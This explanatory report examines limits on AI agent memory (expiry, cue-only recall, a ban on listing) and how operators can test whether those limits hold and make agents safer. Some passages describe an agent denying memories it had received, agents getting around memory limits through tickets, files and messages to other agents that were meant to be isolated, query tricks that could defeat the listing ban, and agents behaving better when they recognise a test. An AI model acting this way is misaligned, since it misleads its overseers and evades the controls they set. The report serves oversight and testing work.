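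For an ordinary fact, each of these methods has a weakness. Writing a new summary requires the other memories that went into the old one, and some of them may have expired under rolling loss. A redaction marker can reveal too much, since "Tom Okafor cannot eat [REDACTED]" still shows that he has a dietary restriction. Scrubbing the words "nuts" and "allergy" would miss a sentence about keeping almonds off his table. If the program has recorded which memories went into each summary, the surest method is to delete every summary that drew on the allergy note, although this also deletes whatever else was in them.

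A memory may be held in a cache, a temporary copy that software keeps to save time, such as the results of a recent search. It may also be in the context window of a running session and in the log of past searches. The program should clear the cache and the log entries, and end any session that has recalled the memory.

Backups keep memories after they expire from the store. If the company makes a backup every night and keeps each for 30 days, a memory that expires on 22 April survives in a backup until about 21 May. If it keeps backups for a year, a memory really lasts well over a year. Restoring an old backup would also bring back everything deleted since, so the program needs a list of deleted memories' identifiers to delete them again. Frazier and Joseph doubt that users can trust a company to purge their memories from every backup and training set. Training sets are the harder problem,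 because deleting a record from the store doesn't change a model already trained on it.

RAND gives three options of unequal strength for stored memory: disabling, encrypting and purging it. Disabling a memory stops the agent from retrieving it but leaves the data in place, so it wouldn't satisfy a request for erasure. Encryption could help with backups. If the program encrypts each memory in the backups with a separate key, destroying that key makes every backup copy of the memory unreadable at once, provided that no copy of the key survives. RAND wants to protect privacy and also to prevent the reuse of dangerous queries and of tool results from earlier sessions, so an operator should purge saved prompts and tool results as well as facts about people.

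Some copies are outside the company. Article 19 of the GDPR requires the company to tell everyone who received the data, in this case the caterer, about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

The assistant could also learn the allergy again by reading Priya's old e-mail. To prevent this, the company would have to delete the e-mail or stop the assistant from saving new memories about Okafor's health. A rule against saving "Okafor's nut allergy" would itself record the allergy, so the rule should name only the person and the general subject.

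A successful deletion can still hurt the person who asked for it. Frazier and Joseph imagine a user who tells an agent to forget their peanut allergy, forgets having done so, and is hospitalized months later after the agent orders lunch. The console could at least warn people before they delete such a fact.

### What the agent can truthfully say about its memory

If Priya asks the assistant what it remembers about her, her question is treated like any other cue. The search might return five of the 60 memories the store holds about her, and the assistant has no way of knowing about the other 55, so it would be wrong to tell her that the five are everything. If none of the 60 resembles her question closely enough, the search returns nothing, and the assistant would mislead her by saying "I don't remember anything about you."

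The assistant can't confirm a deletion to Okafor either, because it can't tell a deleted memory from one that the search missed.

An agent can also misreport memories it has recalled. In an anecdote on an AI safety forum, a developer describes telling a system about a course she had completed. The system replied that it hadn't known about the course and had no memory of earlier conversations. But she had told it six days before, and the text the model received included her earlier sentence, labelled as part of a previous conversation. The developer knows this because she saves the full text of every call.

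She searched for similar denials in 88 calls that contained memories and found only this one, though her search may have missed some. The model may have overlooked the memory in a long context, not treated stored text as something it remembered, or repeated a stock sentence about having no memory. The developer couldn't rule out deliberate concealment but considered it the least supported explanation. One case isn't enough to tell how common such denials are, but it shows that better search wouldn't prevent all of them.

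Questions about what the store contains should therefore go to a listing that the operator provides. When Priya asks, the assistant could tell her what it recalls, say that there may be more, and direct her to a page where she can log in and see every memory about her. The page would read directly from the database, so the list would never enter the assistant's context window. The operator should also state in the assistant's fixed instructions that it has a long-term memory, that it sees only part of this memory at a time, and that most memories last 50 days, so that it can describe its memory accurately even when a search returns nothing.

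The program shouldn't depend on the assistant to give these directions, since the system in the anecdote denied having a memory at all. A permanent link in the chat window would be more reliable.

### Whether an agent can trust its own memory

The same developer reports that her logging software once recorded a refusal that never happened. The system treated the record as its own memory and added details to it. Anything that can write to an agent's store can change what the agent treats as its past, and the agent may be unable to detect the change.

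Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Such an agent's memory is a history of its actions and observations, stored in the environment, which can alter it. If the agent always acts the same way on the same history, its one test is to look for an action it would never have taken, which would show that the history is false.

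A false history can pass the test. Suppose the environment lets the agent act for ten steps, then erases the last five and changes the last remaining observation. The agent chose every action still in the history before that observation, so those actions still pass. The environment can repeat this indefinitely, and Orseau and Ring prove that the number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to time.

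A trustworthy clock would expose the missing steps. But Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that an environment could still keep deceiving an agent that seeks rewards. In some environments the agent eventually becomes predictable, so the environment could fabricate a convincing history of the right length. They think an agent that seeks knowledge would be harder to deceive because its actions are harder to predict.

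The office assistant is in a weaker position than these agents. Many of its memories record what other people said, so it has no action of its own to check. It also loses memories continually, so gaps in its history are normal, and without a list it can't compare its current memories with last week's.

The operator's program has to do the checking instead. It could digitally sign each memory when saving it, using a key kept away from the store, and verify the signature before each recall. This would reveal a later change by anyone without the key, but not a memory that was false from the start, such as the refusal that never happened. The operator could also still alter a memory and sign it again, a power that DeChant's second principle deliberately gives people.

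The assistant therefore shouldn't treat a recalled memory as proof of anything important. If it remembers that the finance director approved a payment, it should find the approval in the finance system before it sends the money.

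## Measuring what the limits cost in usefulness

The three limits barely reduce the office assistant's usefulness on some tasks but make others impossible. An average success rate doesn't show this difference, so an operator should first sort tasks by what kind of memory they require.

| What the task needs | Example | Cue-only recall | Rolling loss | Ban on listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One relevant fact | What can't Tom Okafor eat? | Little harm if the cue is close to the fact | Severe harm once the fact expires | Little harm |
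| The latest version of a changed fact | What is the lunch cap now? | Can return an old version | Removes the old version, and later the current one | The assistant can't check for a newer version |
| A count or comparison over many episodes | How many invoices did we dispute last month? | Severe harm: a search returns only a few | Severe harm for periods longer than 50 days | Severe harm: no other way to find the rest |
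| A skill learned over months | How do we get a large expense claim approved? | Little harm if one memory holds all the steps | Severe harm unless someone renews the memory | Some harm: the assistant can't browse past attempts |

### Twenty-three disputed invoices

On 10 April the manager asks, "How many invoices did we dispute last month?" The store holds 23 memories of disputes in March, one for each invoice. A top-5 search returns five of them, and the assistant may well answer "five" because it cannot find out that 18 more exist.

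Raising k to 23 wouldn't be enough, because some of the 23 results would be disputes from April or invoices that nobody disputed. Searching again with different wording would find more, but nothing would show when the assistant had found them all.

The operator's program can do the counting instead. When it saves a memory about a dispute, it labels the memory with the kind of event and the invoice number. When the assistant asks how many invoices were disputed in March, the program counts the different invoice numbers and returns "23". The assistant gets the right answer without seeing the text of any memory.

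A counting tool that accepted any query would undermine the ban on listing. The assistant could ask how many memories mention a security audit on 2 March, then on 3 March, and so on for each day, until it had the dates of all the audits. The tool should offer a short menu of event types and give counts only for whole months.

Rolling loss can also make the count too low. The earliest March disputes expire on 20 April, so a count after that date would miss them. If the manager asked on 10 April about the whole first quarter, memories from only 40 of its 90 days would remain. At March's rate, the tool would find about 30 of 67 disputes. The program could avoid this by saving each month's total before the memories expire. The total is a derived copy that outlasts its sources, but it contains nothing about any particular dispute. The finance system should already have the answer for invoices,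 so the tool is more useful for things that no other system records, such as how often a caterer came late.

### Benchmarks that mostly ask for one or two facts

Most published tests of agent memory involve little counting. Two common ones, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, ask questions about long conversation histories. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026) found in *From Recall to Forgetting* that 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's need evidence from at most two earlier sessions. A search that returns only the top five matches can do well on such questions and still fail to count invoices.

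The Memora benchmark simulates users whose plans and preferences keep changing for up to three months. Questions about the three-month histories draw on an average of 28 sessions and as many as 309, after an average of 15 updates or deletions. Its creators tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. The models often used information that was no longer valid, and the memory systems helped only a little. All six systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, though, so a newer model might make better use of the same memories.

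Memora's score takes outdated information into account:

score = max(0, *P* − λ(1 − *A*))

*P* is the share of the required current facts that an answer includes. *A* is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts to check. Suppose a good lunch order for Okafor has to reflect three current facts, including the allergy, and ignore an old price cap of £18 that has since gone up to £20. An order that gets all three right but follows the old cap scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. An order that misses only the allergy scores 0.67.

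The formula weights every fact equally, so an order that could put Okafor in hospital scores only slightly worse than one that is off by £2. An operator using this kind of score should separately count failures on facts that are dangerous to get wrong.

### Finding the current version

Suppose Finance raises the lunch cap to £20 on 20 April. The old note of 2 April stays in the store until 22 May, so for 32 days a search can return both caps. For the next 18 days it can return only the current one. On 9 June the new note expires too, and the store no longer holds a note of any cap.

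While the store holds both notes, the program can at least show the agent which is newer. *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* (2026), a Microsoft paper, reports that giving the model today's date and each memory's date consistently raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

A stricter program would return only the newest version. This rule alone does well on a leading test of forgetting, MemoryAgentBench, which *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) introduced. Some of its questions are meant to test "selective forgetting". For these, the agent receives a list of up to 18,332 numbered statements and, where they contradict each other, has to answer using the newest.

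Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a program that uses no language model and keeps only the last statement about each property of each subject. It answered 80% of the 800 questions correctly, compared with 75% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the whole list. On the three lists they hadn't used to develop the program, it scored 74.5% and Gemini scored 68.5%. When the program kept the first statement instead of the last, it incorrectly answered 526 of the 642 questions it had previously got right.

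An agent that received the ten best matches from a keyword search scored 36%. Poor search explains only part of this. For 496 questions, the results contained every statement that the program had used, yet the agent still got 234 wrong, and retrieving more results would not have helped with those. Each result was a 512-token block, so the agent, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, had to find the newest version among roughly 350 statements.

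Some of the questions also penalise correct forgetting. One list states that the capital of India is New Delhi and later that it is Grosseto, but the official answer to a question that depends on this is New Delhi. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found 67 questions whose official answer seems to rely on an overwritten statement. They do not call these answers wrong, but an agent that followed the instructions exactly would lose marks on those questions.

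*CMI-Mem* (2026) also points out that the model that writes the answer may detect a contradiction and rely on its training instead of the memory it received, so the score partly reflects the model. An operator can avoid this by testing with invented office facts, such as Tom Okafor's diet, which are not in any model's training data.

Two newer benchmarks resemble office work more closely. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) has 234 scenarios that test whether a memory system tracks the consequences of a change. For example, if the assistant had saved "lunch for six can cost £108", the new cap would make that note wrong too, even though nobody had contradicted it. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tests what an agent does with its memories. An assistant might correctly answer that room 4B is closed and still book it, and only a check of the bookings would reveal the mistake.

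### Skills and past attempts

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems can give an agent what an employee learns from months in an office, such as how its systems work and where they go wrong. Its 451 questions were about particular websites, including an online shop's admin pages and a system for office requests. Each memory system received records of up to 500 earlier tasks, about 115 million tokens in all, and passed evidence from them to a separate model, which answered the question. Without any records, the best model got 14% right.

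A simple search over excerpts raised this to 40%. The researchers' own search system, which stores observations, events and strategy notes separately, reached 58%. An off-the-shelf coding agent that could browse the records as files scored 69%, and one that also had an index of the records and some helper scripts scored 72.5%.

The gap of about 15 points between the researchers' two systems is the closest estimate here of how much usefulness is lost by banning listing. The estimate is rough because the file-browsing agent could also read whole records, write its own searches and take much longer. The off-the-shelf version of that agent needed about three minutes per question, nearly seven times as long as the search system.

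An operator could keep some of the benefit by having a separate agent browse the files and pass short answers to the office assistant. The assistant wouldn't see a list, but it could ask the other agent for one, so the operator would have to restrict the assistant's questions.

Wu and colleagues also found that many answers appear only in records of failed attempts. If the office assistant kept only its successes, it might never learn that the expense system rejects claims without a cost code.

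### Deleting bad and unused experiences

Failures can also do harm, because an agent may copy them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents. One answered questions about health records, one planned a car's path and one identified attacks on a network. After each task, the program could save the task and the agent's solution as a record. For later tasks, it retrieved the most similar records as examples. The table gives each agent's success rate and, in brackets, the number of records left in the store.

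| What the program kept | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Every solution | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Solutions that a language model approved | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| Solutions that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |
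| Checked solutions, without rarely used ones | 39.0% (302) | 50.9% (467) | 61.8% (148) |
| Checked solutions, without ones that had led to poor results | 42.7% (784) | 51.8% (846) | 67.7% (755) |
| Checked solutions, with both kinds of deletion | 42.9% (248) | 49.8% (323) | 63.5% (82) |

Agents that saved every solution did worse than agents that saved nothing new. The more closely a new task resembled an old one, the more closely the agent copied the old solution, so mistakes spread from record to record. Checking solutions before saving them largely prevented this. The health agent was just as accurate after the program deleted 70% of the checked records for lack of use.

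The check against known answers stands in for a careful human reviewer, which few operators could afford for every task. A language model was a much less reliable judge. When it decided which records had led to poor results, deleting those records lowered the network agent's success rate from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deleting rarely used records lowered success rates by at most 1.5 points, whichever check was used.

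Deleting records because they go unused is still risky for rarely needed but important facts, such as allergies. None of these agents deleted records by age, so the study doesn't directly test a 50-day expiry date. Most of its experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and a newer model might copy bad examples less readily.

Xiong and colleagues' findings are consistent with Wu and colleagues' if the program saves failures as warnings. The note "Claim rejected: no cost code" is useful, but saving the rejected claim as an example of how to file one makes the agent more likely to repeat the mistake.

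### How small the store can get

*Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents* shows how accuracy changes as a memory store shrinks. The test used the longer version of LongMemEval, which has 500 questions, each with 475 sessions of conversation. The program removed near-duplicates and low-scoring memories until the rest fitted within a fixed limit. GPT-4o, now an old model, then answered each question using the results of a search of the remaining memories.

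| Size of the store | All questions | A fact the user mentioned in one session | Questions spanning several sessions | Changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 71.2% | 92.9% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| 200,000 tokens | 70.1% | 85.7% | 58.3% | 74.4% |
| 115,000 tokens | 65.6% | 82.9% | 57.9% | 69.2% |
| 50,000 tokens | 49.2% | 50.0% | 39.1% | 56.4% |
| 25,000 tokens | 38.8% | 34.3% | 24.8% | 48.7% |

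Wu and colleagues put the full histories at about 1.5 million tokens, so the 200,000-token store held roughly an eighth of the material. It scored only 1.1 points lower overall than the full store, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But searches returned 35 results from the reduced stores and only ten from the full store, which may have hidden some of the loss.

Accuracy fell quickly below 200,000 tokens. It fell most for facts from a single session, presumably because the program had deleted the only sentence that contained them.

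The deletion rule also differed a lot from rolling loss, because it scored importance mainly by a message's length and position in the conversation and gave age almost no weight. LongMemEval has few repeated or contradictory facts, so deletion had little chance to improve the answers.

In the shorter version of the test, merging similar memories into summaries cut accuracy from 78.4% to 48.4%. Wei and colleagues, however, found that merging helped FadeMem. The results may differ because the Microsoft system merged memories without a language model.

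The same paper found that a half-life of about 29 days worked best for another task, predicting which events in a software project's issue tracker would matter later. "Retention precision" rose from 75.4% with everything kept to 97.2% with merging and forgetting. If this is precision in the usual sense, it is the share of kept events that proved useful, and it doesn't measure how many useful events the program deleted. The data covered only three months, so they couldn't show any benefit from keeping memories longer.

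### When forgetting helps and when it harms

Forgetting does little to reduce an agent's usefulness if the agent won't need the information again or can quickly relearn it. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) demonstrates this with small neural networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the images and their labels differently. Every second task was the same one, and each of the others appeared only once.

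A network that could practise on only 1,000 stored examples did about as well on current tasks as one with room for a million, even though it soon forgot the tasks that never returned. Periodically wiping both the stored examples and what the network had learned hurt performance considerably when each task lasted 2,000 steps, but had little effect at 20,000 steps because the network had time to relearn.

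When the researchers shrank the network from 1,000 units per layer to ten, wiping it made it more accurate. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* attributes this result to larger memories making systems less flexible. But the two versions in the experiment had room for the same number of examples and differed only in whether the researchers wiped them, so the benefit came from resetting an overloaded network, not from storing less.

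The reasoning about relearning applies to a text store too. The assistant can safely forget last month's sandwich order, which nobody will ask about, and the location of the projector, which it can look up. But if it forgets Okafor's nut allergy, it may get no reminder until an allergic reaction happens.

The agent does better without stale and wrong memories. Forgetting does the most harm when a fact rarely matters but is dangerous to get wrong. If a fact is needed at random times, once every *T* days on average, and expires after *L* days, the chance that it expires before its next use is *e*^(−*L*/*T*).

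| How often the fact matters | Expiry after 50 days | After 100 days | After 500 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a week | 0.1% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Once a month | 19% | 4% | Almost 0% |
| Twice a year | 76% | 58% | 6% |
| Once in two years | 93% | 87% | 50% |

If memories lasted ten times as long, the agent would still forget half of the facts that matter once in two years, and its store would grow to 100,000 memories. The few facts that are dangerous to forget therefore belong in the separate permanent store.

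### The economic case against strong limits

Some of what an agent learns is valuable because it builds up over months. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, Herd compares an agent without memory to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office tasks by following instructions, but few employers would hire them for knowledge work. Even data entry has common errors and odd cases that people learn to recognise, and a short tip like "watch that these two fields aren't reversed" can help an ordinary worker a lot. Herd concludes that agents that can learn on the job will have a large economic advantage.

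The comparison fits an agent with no store better than one with a 50-day store. An agent with a 50-day store is more like a colleague who forgets whatever you told him more than seven weeks ago. Suppose the assistant needs to remember 40 of the manager's corrections. Repeating each one every 50 days would mean about 290 reminders a year, or nearly ten hours at two minutes each.

Adding the corrections to the assistant's fixed instructions would take much less time. But Herd notes that writing ever more detailed instructions for agents is reportedly as maddening as supervising a person without memory. Instructions also leave out what nobody thinks to write down. For example, after dozens of small incidents, an experienced assistant might learn which suppliers' invoices tend to contain mistakes.

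Herd gives no figures for the advantage, so his argument doesn't show how much usefulness an agent would lose under a 50-day limit. It does suggest that the loss depends on the job. For booking rooms and ordering lunch, 50 days may be plenty. An assistant that manages difficult suppliers would lose much more, and an operator whose competitors' agents remember everything would be under pressure to relax the limits.

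### Choosing k and the half-life

An operator can measure how much the limits reduce usefulness by testing the assistant on a few hundred past requests. The test needs a read-only copy of the store as it stood before each request and a way to check results, such as whether the assistant booked an open room. Counting questions should go to the counting tool before tuning starts, because otherwise a question about 23 invoices would raise k for every request, including lunch orders.

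Facts that are rarely needed but dangerous to forget should be tested separately. If 1% of requests involve an allergy, an assistant that forgets every allergy lowers its average score by only one percentage point. When the assistant fails this test, the operator should add the missing facts to the permanent store rather than make every memory last longer.

The ban on listing is either on or off, so the operator can only test it by running the same requests with and without a list. Fading and cue-only recall have adjustable settings, which the operator should vary one at a time, starting with k. The table gives invented results for 400 requests, with a 50-day lifetime and 20 searches a day. The middle column assumes that searches return memories at random.

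| k | Share of its memories the assistant ever sees | Successful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 61% |
| 3 | 26% | 78% |
| 5 | 39% | 84% |
| 10 | 63% | 85% |
| 20 | 86% | 85% |

Success rises steeply with the share of memories the assistant sees, then levels off. Lowering k from 20 to 5 hardly changes success, but lowering it further causes a drop, so the operator should choose 5. With a k of 10, the assistant would succeed on four more requests out of 400 but would see 63% of its memories instead of 39%.

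Next, the operator keeps k at 5 and varies the half-life. If the program deletes memories when their score falls to a tenth, half-lives of 8, 15, 30 and 60 days make them last about 27, 50, 100 and 200 days. The store then holds roughly 5,300, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 memories. This time the operator should plot success against the size of the store, because a longer lifetime doesn't change the share of memories that the assistant ever sees. All the requests have to come from at least 200 days after the assistant started work, because in a younger store the longest setting would have nothing extra to keep.

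The Microsoft paper's results follow this kind of curve. Accuracy rose by 27 points between 25,000 and 115,000 tokens and by another 4.5 points up to 200,000. Keeping everything added only 1.1 points more, so 200,000 tokens would have been a sensible place to stop. In other cases, success may rise as the half-life gets shorter, which means old memories are reducing it. The operator should then keep shortening the half-life until success begins to fall.

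A small fall in scores may be due to chance. Even with 500 questions, the Microsoft paper's overall scores have a margin of error of about four points either way. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran their retrieval agent three times with identical settings, 35 to 37 of its 800 results changed between runs. The operator should run each setting several times on the same requests and decide beforehand how large a fall to accept.

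After choosing the half-life, the operator should test k again. If the store has doubled, twice as many sandwich orders may be competing with the allergy note for the same five places.

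## Testing whether the limits hold and whether they help

The choice of k and half-life limits an agent's memory only if the store applies those settings correctly. A deletion job can fail, a summary can preserve an old fact, and an agent can find records of its past in places that the store's rules don't cover. An operator can test for each of these problems, but it is harder to find out whether the limits make the agent any safer.

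### Planting facts to test loss

To test rolling loss, the operator plants marked facts in the assistant's store and asks for them at several ages. A marked fact is one the assistant could know only from its memory, such as "The code for the Harbour Room safe is HERON-4471." Chen and colleagues drew their planted codes from about 5.6 billion possible strings, so a correct answer was almost certainly not a guess. Since codes are unusually easy to delete, some planted facts should be ordinary statements, such as one about an invented client's allergy.

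The assistant might guess an allergy correctly, so the test needs a control. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) gave one agent a secret and then deleted the original record. A matched agent went through the same steps but never received the secret. One direct question recovered about two thirds of the secrets from the first agent and none from the second. The secrets survived in a summary that repeated the original text word for word, so the two-thirds figure mainly measures how well a small, old model could read that summary.

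For the office assistant, the operator could plant 60 facts and ask for each of them at four ages.

| Age of the fact | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | The assistant recalls most of them | The search is poor, so silence later on proves nothing |
| 49 days | The assistant recalls most of them | The program deletes memories too early |
| 51 days | The assistant recalls none | The deletion job failed or a copy survived |
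| 120 days | The assistant recalls none | The program or the agent keeps renewing the fact |

The program should summarise half of the facts on about day 40. These facts will also disappear on time if each summary inherits the date of its oldest source; otherwise, the assistant will still recall them on day 51. Any fact that the assistant recalls after day 50 counts as a failure unless the control guesses it.

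Some facts may remain even if the agent recalls none of the 60. When a test finds no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of facts tested (with 95% confidence), which is 5% here. Planting 300 facts would lower that limit to 1%.

### Why silence doesn't prove loss

An agent with cue-only recall often misses memories that are still in its store, so its failure to answer is weak evidence of forgetting. To measure how weak this evidence is, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026, *MemCut*) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations. For each secret, they also included ordinary messages that together implied it without stating it. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner record might name the owner's spouse.

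After deleting memories, researchers asked the model about each secret in two ways, first using the system's own search and then giving it every surviving memory connected to the secret. When only the messages that stated the secrets were deleted, 85 to 99% of the secrets were still recoverable by the second method. When a language model chose ten more messages to delete for each secret, 39 to 76% were still recoverable. In one of these set-ups, the system's own search recovered only 10% of the secrets, while the surviving memories supported 44%, so an operator who tested only by asking the assistant would have missed most of the recoverable secrets.

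The operator should therefore also check the database. It can search every record, summary and log for the planted codes, and give a separate model all the surviving memories connected to each ordinary fact. *MemCut* tests deletion on request, where the program has to identify which messages reveal the secret. Expiry dates avoid that step because they remove everything of the same age, but clues that arrive on different days expire on different days.

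Suppose the assistant learns on day 1 that a supplier's code begins with NORTH, on day 20 that the next part is HERON, and on day 40 that the last part is 417. It loses the first part after day 51, the second after day 70 and the third after day 90, so it can't rebuild the whole code after day 51 but can still reveal some of it until day 90. Saleh and colleagues tested three-part codes like this one. Three models rebuilt 62 to 99% of the codes when every part was in a separate record and the rule for joining them was stated. When the number was missing, they rebuilt none but still revealed the other two parts in most cases, so the test should count partial answers separately.

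Scoring can hide failures too. Saleh and colleagues asked models to put their answers in one format while the scoring program expected another. Two models scored zero, although about three quarters of their replies contained the secret. Refusals to one kind of prompt can be just as misleading. In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code in response to prompts that posed as a developer's debugging command, but it did when asked directly. Someone should read a sample of the raw replies.

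Asking about a fact can keep it from fading, as with Edogun and colleagues' test questions, so the test needs a read-only copy of the store. When Saleh and colleagues let one agent save the secrets it had just recovered, it could repeat all 76 in a new session, compared with 64 when it hadn't saved them.

Failures seem likely in practice. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested common memory systems and found none that reliably forgot when asked. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls forgetting the least-measured part of agent memory and recommends measuring it separately from task success. For example, if an expired £18 price cap survived in a summary, the assistant might order a cheaper lunch than it needed to, and nobody would notice because the lunch would still arrive.

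### Estimating how much of the store the agent can reach

The operator knows that the store holds 10,000 memories and can log which ones each search returns, but the log doesn't show how many more would come up if the agent kept searching. Biologists have the same problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They solve it by capture and recapture, which means catching some fish, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

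The operator can do this with two rounds of recall on a frozen copy of the store. It has to be frozen because the live store replaces 2% of its memories every day. The agent starts the second round with an empty context window and no notes from the first. If each round brings up 400 different memories and 80 appear in both, then a fifth of the second round had already come up in the first. The first round's 400 memories are therefore about a fifth of what the agent can reach. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives the general formula:

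reachable memories ≈ (first round × second round) ÷ overlap = (400 × 400) ÷ 80 = 2,000

Chance alone gives this estimate a range of roughly 1,650 to 2,350. A bigger problem is that the formula assumes every reachable memory is equally likely to come up. Suppose the agent can reach all 10,000, but 1,000 of them, mostly about catering, have a 28% chance of coming up in each round, while the other 9,000 have a 1 in 75 chance. Each round would then return about 280 common memories and 120 obscure ones. About 78 of the common ones and two of the obscure ones would appear in both rounds. The totals are again 400 memories per round and 80 in both, so the formula still gives 2,000, a fifth of the right answer.

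Uneven recall makes the estimate too low because the easy memories keep coming back, which makes it look as though the agent is running out of new ones. If *v* is the variance of the memories' chances divided by the square of their average, then

estimate ≈ true number ÷ (1 + *v*)

In this example *v* is 4.

Top-k search makes recall uneven because it returns only the k best matches. *Ranking Bias in Deep Web Size Estimation Using Capture Recapture Method* (Lu, 2010) describes this problem in websites that limit their results in the same way. The usual methods underestimate a site's size when queries match more records than it shows. Almost any query to a similarity search matches more records than the search returns, unless the minimum score is high. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses a related estimate, based on how many items turn up once and how many twice, and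 treats it as a lower bound.

The second round also has to be independent of the first. Repeating the same searches would increase the overlap and lower the estimate further. Avoiding subjects from the first round would reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, possibly above the true size of the reachable store.

To test whether the agent can recall its obscure memories at all, the operator can plant 200 notes on unusual subjects before the first round. If the agent recalls these notes as rarely as the obscure memories in the example, about five should come up over the two rounds, and if it can't recall them, none will.

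The operator should decide in advance what share of the store is too much for an agent to uncover. If the limit is 4,000 memories, an estimate of 6,000 is a clear failure. An estimate of 2,000 is a pass only if the planted notes also stay hidden, because the method tends to underestimate. The test is worth running twice, once with ordinary office tasks to see what normal work reveals, and once with an agent told to find as many memories as it can, to see how much the search allows.

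### Looking for memories outside the store

Besides using mail search, an agent can get around the limits on the store through records it leaves elsewhere and through other agents, and the 50-day rule covers neither. An agent that writes code leaves comments and commit messages in a repository, and one that handles requests leaves notes on tickets. The office assistant also writes to shared documents and calendars, and it may exchange messages with other agents that have their own memories.

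To test for this, the operator gives the assistant tasks that involve a marked fact, such as filing a ticket about the Harbour Room safe, and lets it work normally. The operator then empties the store and asks a fresh copy of the assistant, with the same tools, for the fact. If the copy answers correctly, the memory limits have failed, even if the store itself works. The operator can repeat the question with one tool removed at a time to find where the answer came from.

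The test should also search files and logs for the marked fact. *Remembering More, Risking More* used this method with agents that had access to passwords and other credentials. The researchers checked the agents' replies, the files they wrote and the log of their tool calls, because an agent might leave a password out of its reply but still copy it into a file.

The search has to cover everywhere the agent can write, including places nobody meant it to use. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The AI evaluation organisation METR published their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, in August.

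Deleting old tickets and code would usually be unacceptable, because people need them. The operator could instead give the assistant a version of each tool that shows only items from the last 50 days, plus any documents that a task names. If that would make the assistant useless, the operator should accept that it is an agent with long-term memory and test it as one.

### Comparing fresh, full and limited memory

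A store can pass all these tests without making the assistant safer. To test whether the limits help, the operator needs to compare three versions of the assistant with the same model and instructions. The first starts with an empty store. The second has months of work in a permanent store that it can list, and the third has the same months of work in a store with the three limits. All three attempt the same capability and safety tasks.

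The table shows some possible results, as the share of safety tasks in which each version does something unsafe.

| Fresh | Full memory | Limited memory | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | Memory did no measurable harm, so the limits had nothing to prevent |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | The limits helped |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | Memory did harm and the limits didn't help |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | The limits did harm, perhaps by deleting a safety instruction |

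The capability tasks should include some that require combining two memories, since experiments have barely tested whether agents do this. The operator could plant pairs like the director who approves small invoices unread and the supplier who splits large bills. The two memories would be 20 days apart in half of the pairs and 80 days apart in the other half. The assistant with limited memory should be unable to combine memories 80 days apart. If the assistant with full memory can't combine the memories at either interval, preventing such combinations isn't yet a reason to limit this model's memory.

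A fourth version, with its store full of harmless memories from another office, would control for the extra text in the context window. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used neutral memories this way in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, which tested whether remembered traits such as impatience or thrift led agents to choose worse tool settings when those traits were irrelevant. Across eight models, memories of such traits degraded 38 to 83% of tool calls, compared with 5 to 12% for neutral memories.

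*Remembering More, Risking More* reports the published experiment closest to this comparison. The researchers fed streams of office work to agents with eight kinds of memory. After every 200 interactions, they froze the memory and gave each agent the same 40 requests, with and without the frozen memory. In the two synthetic offices, agents that searched broadly through a long history gave unsafe responses to about 30 to 50% of requests. An agent whose memory favoured recent material stayed at about 10 to 20%, however long the history grew. This is the best evidence so far that something like rolling loss helps.

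The researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble for at least one kind of memory in a pilot run, so the percentages don't describe everyday risk. Their measure also counts a response only if the agent was unsafe with memory and safe without it. This means an agent without memory always scores zero, and the measure ignores cases where memory made an agent safer. A three-way comparison should count changes in both directions.

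Every version of the agent has to get the same requests at every stage. When researchers simply counted unsafe responses as an agent worked through a real mailbox from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, the total rose whether or not the agent had memory. The e-mails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive, so the rise wasn't evidence against memory.

The experiment could make the limits look less useful than they are, and this bias would be hard to remove. If DeChant is right that memory helps an agent recognise tests, the assistant with full memory may behave better in the experiment than at work.

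### Why synthetic histories may not be enough

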